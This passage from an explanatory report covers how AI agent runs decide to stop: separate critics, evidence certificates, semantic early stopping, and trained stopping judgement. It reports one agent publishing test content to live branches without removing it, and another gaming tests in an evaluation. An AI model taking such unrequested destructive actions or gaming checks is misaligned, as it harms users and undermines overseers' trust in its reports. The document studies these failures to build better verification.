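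The table shows average gains in percentage points and cost as a multiple of the cost without the added checking.

| Who checks | Gain, Terminal-Bench | Gain, SWE-bench Verified | Cost, Terminal-Bench | Cost, SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, after an early request to recheck | 4.8 | 4.1 | 1.13 | 1.20 |
| Agent, after a rejection (three designs) | 2.1 to 6.0 | 4.1 to 6.2 | 1.60 to 1.76 | 1.48 to 1.56 |
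| Separate critic (four designs) | 5.9 to 9.5 | 3.9 to 6.6 | 1.13 to 1.25 | 1.00 to 1.04 |

On Terminal-Bench, a rejection typically led agents to take 12 to 19 further steps, compared with 4 to 6 after a request to inspect their changes. But the rejection contained no information about what was wrong, so the agent had to find the fault itself.

A critic could find errors that the agent's own checks miss. In one task, Qwen3.7-Max rewrote a COBOL program in Python that passed its own checks. The critic tested an arithmetic underflow and found that the Python version wrote a minus sign that COBOL's unsigned field leaves out. The agent reproduced the fault, fixed it and passed the external grader. Without a critic, the same model declared success after its own comparisons but failed.

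Rechecking can also do damage. When Kimi-K2.7-Code was asked to recheck a deployment, it published test content to the live branches, did not remove it, and failed the task.

On SWE-bench Verified, the best rejection design gained almost as much as the best critic, so the critic's main advantage there is its lower cost. The task sets were small, all the critics used the same model, and a critic lowered the score for some coding models.

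It isn't clear how much of the agent's own account a critic should see. In *StateAct* (2026), a runtime for agents that operate a computer, the critic gets only the original instruction and access to the machine, not the agent's plan or its reasons for finishing. It also rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent created. Withholding the agent's account should protect the critic from the confident language that misled Advani's judges. Zhang and colleagues gave some critics only the task and the agent's changes, and others the full record of the run as well. The full record helped on Terminal-Bench, gave mixed results on SWE-bench Verified, and made the critics less useful on visual tasks.

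### Answers that carry their evidence

For questions with a computable answer, Liu replaces the critic with a deterministic program. Suppose an agent has to report how much higher March sales were in one region than in another. Before the run, a trusted specification lists the required parts of the answer, the regions and dates they must cover, and the calculations the agent may use. The runtime records each tool result during the run.

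To finish, the agent submits a certificate. Each claim in it has four parts:

(part of the answer, value, records used, calculation).

The verifier first confirms that the certificate belongs to this task and this set of records and has every required part. It then checks that each cited record exists, comes from a successful call, and covers the right region and month. Finally, it repeats the calculation. If the result matches the agent's value within a set tolerance, the agent may stop. Otherwise, the run continues and the verifier returns reason codes.

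Liu built 48 synthetic tasks and made nine versions of each, one of them sound and eight with a deliberate fault:

- a signal of completion with no claims behind it
- evidence about the wrong entity
- a tool error hidden inside an apparently successful call
- the wrong entity or date range
- a missing part of the answer
- a value altered after retrieval
- a citation to a record that doesn't exist
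- a repeated call when another way forward was available.

The correct decision is to finish on the sound version and continue on the others. The table covers the 36 tasks held back for the final test. The existing critic is a component from another agent program.

| Stopping rule | Wrong completions, of 288 | Sound answers refused, of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Completion word | 252 | 0 |
| Agent's self-check | 252 | 0 |
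| Existing critic | 252 | 0 |
| Language model that reads the full record | 56 | 18 |
| Certificate and verifier | 0 | 0 |

Liu chose faults that match the verifier's requirements, and he notes that this favours the verifier. The perfect score therefore shows that the verifier works as designed, but not how often it would catch a fault that nobody anticipated.

A second experiment with live runs is more informative. Agents began from either a finished or an unfinished state and could make up to four decisions and three more tool calls. In 66 runs from an unfinished state, the existing critic, combined with its own program's recovery rule, let the agent stop without adequate support 40 times, while the certificate never did. Across all 132 runs, agents reached 97 supported completions with the certificate and 92 with the critic.

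Neither rule prevented an agent that began from a finished state from stopping. Subtracting those runs leaves 31 supported completions from an unfinished state with the certificate and 26 with the critic. The certificate prevented 40 wrong stops but added only five completions, and the other 35 runs ended without an acceptable answer. That is still an improvement for a user who would otherwise have received 40 unsupported answers. The certificate used an average of 0.9 extra decisions and about 4,650 extra tokens per run.

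The certificate guarantees that the answer follows from the records, but the records may be false or the specification may leave out something the user needed. The verifier also accepts only a fixed list of calculations, so it can't check whether, say, a summary is fair.

### When another round changes nothing

Some rules avoid judging whether the result is right and ask only whether more work would improve it. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this on a loop in which one model drafts an answer and another criticises it. A program converts each draft into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If *e*(*t*) is the embedding of draft *t*, the change since the previous draft is

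*d*(*t*) = 1 − cos(*e*(*t*), *e*(*t* − 1)).

The loop stops when the change in meaning stays below 0.06 for two rounds in a row. The full version adds a language model judge that scores each draft for quality. Shrivastava describes this version as stopping only when both the meaning has settled and the quality has stopped rising, but in the published code either condition is enough, which explains why it stopped sooner than the version without the judge.

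He generated six rounds for each of 60 questions and applied every rule to the same drafts. The baseline, a cap of six rounds, scored 0.670 out of 1.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens, against six rounds | Change in quality score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning stops changing | 3.92 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Full version with quality judge | 2.40 | +129% | −0.004 |
| Cap of three rounds | 3.00 | −53% | +0.001 |
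| First draft | 1.00 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Best-scoring draft, chosen afterwards | 2.73 | +170% | +0.115 |

The stopping rule based on meaning saved 38% of the tokens with no detectable loss of quality. But a cap of three rounds saved more, and stopping after the first draft used the fewest tokens and scored best of the practical rules. The judge used more tokens than it saved by cutting rounds. Waiting for the critic's approval saved no tokens, because those runs always went to the sixth round.

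Picking the best draft afterwards raised the score by 0.115, which Shrivastava takes as a sign that finding the best round is the harder problem. Some of that gain is probably noise, since picking the highest of several noisy scores favours drafts the judge overrated. The questions also had short answers that often needed only one draft, so the results may not apply to longer work.

A settled answer can also be wrong. If the agent misreads the question in its first draft and keeps the same reading, the drafts will hardly change. A small edit, such as adding "not", can also matter a great deal, yet the embedding may barely change.

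### Training a model to recognise enough

Liu, Qu and colleagues (2025), in *CaRT*, train a model to judge when it has enough information. (The first author isn't the Liu who designed the certificate.) If *r*(*t*) is the expected quality of an answer given after *t* steps, the aim is to stop at the step that maximises

γᵗ × *r*(*t*),

where γ is at most 1 and a lower value makes delay more costly. With γ = 0.95, suppose a diagnosis has a 60% chance of being right now. A question that would raise this to 62% isn't worth asking, because 0.95 × 0.62 is about 0.59. A question that would raise it to 80% is, because 0.95 × 0.80 is 0.76.

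But the model doesn't have access to these probabilities. The researchers estimated them for simulated conversations between a doctor and a patient by having another model attempt a diagnosis 50 times after each answer. When one answer raised the success rate by at least 50 percentage points, they labelled the conversation "terminate". They then replaced the last question with a less useful one, so that the success rate stayed below 30%, and labelled the new version "continue". GPT-4o wrote an explanation for each label, and the model learned from both.

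The two conversations in a pair have the same length, so length can't explain why one should stop and the other continue. A model trained on ordinary examples seemed to learn to stop based on the number of steps. In three sample conversations, it became more likely to stop as the conversation grew longer, whatever the patient had revealed. A model trained on the pairs became more likely to stop when it received the decisive answer.

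CaRT did better on new medical cases than both the untrained model and a model given ordinary training, and it reached higher accuracy with fewer tokens on a mathematics competition. Its lead was smaller on dermatology cases, which were absent from the training data. The other two models did worse on those cases than a rule that stopped after a fixed number of questions.

It is less clear whether the written explanations help. On 102 conversations, the model trained on pairs alone made the right decision 84.9% of the time, compared with 66.3% for the full method and 56.7% for the untrained model. Liu and colleagues argue that the explanations help the model generalise, but their evidence is a test on about 30 conversations.

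CaRT improves the agent's own judgement without adding an outside check. The agent learns to judge when it has asked enough questions for the model that made the diagnoses during training, and a stronger model might need fewer. The method also requires training cases with known answers.

### Tests are proxies too

The main objection to all these rules is that a verifier is also a proxy. A program can pass every test and still be wrong, and a certificate can satisfy a specification that omits what the user wanted. On this view, replacing a step count with a test suite only gives the agent a different measure to satisfy.

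Plenty of evidence supports the objection. In Zhang and colleagues' runs, two agents checked their work but not the part that was wrong. DeepSeek V4-Flash, which had to make a database query faster, confirmed that the new query returned the same data but missed the requirement on running time. Kimi-K2.7-Code checked that a document compiled but overlooked word substitutions that the task didn't allow. An agent may also game the tests, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in METR's evaluation.

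A loop makes this worse, because each rejected result gives the agent another chance to pass an imperfect check. If a check wrongly accepts a faulty result with probability *f*, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* faulty results gets through is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

With *f* = 5%, this is 14% after three attempts and 40% after ten. Real attempts aren't independent, but a loop that runs until something passes tends to select results that pass because of gaps in the check. Limiting the number of rejections therefore helps, and *StateAct* allows three.

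Some proxies are still better than others despite this objection. An agent can raise its step count by doing anything, but to satisfy the COBOL critic it had to write the correct record for an underflow. A verifier is more useful the harder it is to pass without doing the work. When developers find a gap in a verifier, they can add the case it missed, but no similar fix would make a step count measure correctness.

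A narrow check can be very reliable within its scope. In *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026), a customer gives false information to obtain a cancellation that the company's policy forbids. A program that reads the database blocks the cancellation whatever the customer claims. Agents with the program handled this case correctly in all 16 runs, while other configurations did so at most once in 16. *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations* (2026) describes a similar check for an in-car assistant. The check extracts the actions a reply claims and verifies that the assistant carried them out. It would catch a promised booking that the assistant never made, but not a booking for the wrong day.

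These replies are weakest for open-ended work, such as designing a game or writing a report, where nobody can list the required properties in advance. Zhang and colleagues had people compare the results of 18 visual and interactive tasks without knowing which design had produced them. Designs with a critic won more often than they lost, by 13.2 to 23.8 percentage points, compared with only 2.7 points when the agent rechecked its own work. This suggests that critics can improve open-ended work, but the raters were only choosing the better of two results, which may still be unfinished.

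OpenAI suggests dividing such work into parts that can be checked. In its example, Codex tries to reproduce a finance paper whose random seeds and training data are unavailable. The goal is a report that separates confirmed results, approximate reconstructions and claims Codex couldn't test. No program can decide whether the report is good, but a reader can check whether each claim has a status and supporting evidence. OpenAI advises against using a goal for an instruction like "make this better", because it gives no reliable way to tell when the work is done. A person has to decide when the result is good enough.

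### Exhausted, stuck or complete

Since each signal answers a different question, a runtime can use several and report which one ended the run. *VReAct* (2026) makes a similar distinction between guards, which control the loop, and verifiers, which check correctness. A simple combined rule has four parts, which the runtime applies in order after each step:

1. If the result has changed or the agent claims to be finished, run the verifier. If every required check passes, stop and report "complete".
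2. If the run has reached its limit on steps, tokens or time, stop and report "exhausted".
3. If the repeat detector fires, or the verifier keeps rejecting the work for the same reason, warn the agent once. If nothing changes, stop and report "stuck".
4. Otherwise, continue.

The runtime checks the verifier first so that an agent that finishes on its last permitted step gets credit for it. In the power-converter experiments, some runs that stopped at the token limit had already saved a working model, and reporting only the limit would have hidden this. If the verifier takes a lot of time or compute, the runtime can run it only when the agent claims to be finished or reaches the limit, but the agent's claim alone doesn't decide the outcome.

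| Outcome | Evidence | What to report with it |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | The current result passes every required check | The result and the list of checks |
| Exhausted | The run has reached a limit and the result has not passed | The current result, the failed checks and the amount used |
| Stuck | The same calls or failures recur after a warning | The last failure and what the agent tried |

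"Complete" means only that the result passed the checks, so the list of checks matters. If the only check is that a document compiles, the user should know that.

A verifier needs the other two signals because a rejection doesn't ensure recovery. In another task in *Reason Less, Verify More*, the agent kept trying a forbidden action that the program blocked, instead of finding a permitted plan, and it failed all five attempts. *VReAct* limits rejections at each stage of a task. When an agent reaches the limit, VReAct ends the run without an answer and reports which stage failed, so the developer knows where to look. An agent can also run out of time after learning what is wrong. In one of Zhang and colleagues' runs, the critic correctly identified incomplete cleanup after a cancelled task, but the agent reached its 45-minute limit before completing the repair. More time might have helped,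 since the run was exhausted rather than stuck.

The rule also needs an exception for waiting, which can look like being stuck. Anthropic's `/goal` skips its evaluation while a subagent or background command is running. After 30 minutes, it lists the running tasks and prompts the agent to keep waiting for those making progress and to fix or stop the rest.

In the invented twelve-step repair, a verifier runs the test after each edit. The test fails at step 4 and passes at step 9, so the combined rule reports "complete" at step 9, after 18,000 output tokens. If the cap is 8 steps, the rule reports "exhausted" at step 8, along with the failing test. If the cap is higher but a detector warns after three identical failures and stops the run after four, the rule reports "stuck", also at step 8. Neither label shows that the agent couldn't have done the task, but the developer can tell from either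 one that the test had not passed and whether a limit or a repeated failure ended the run.
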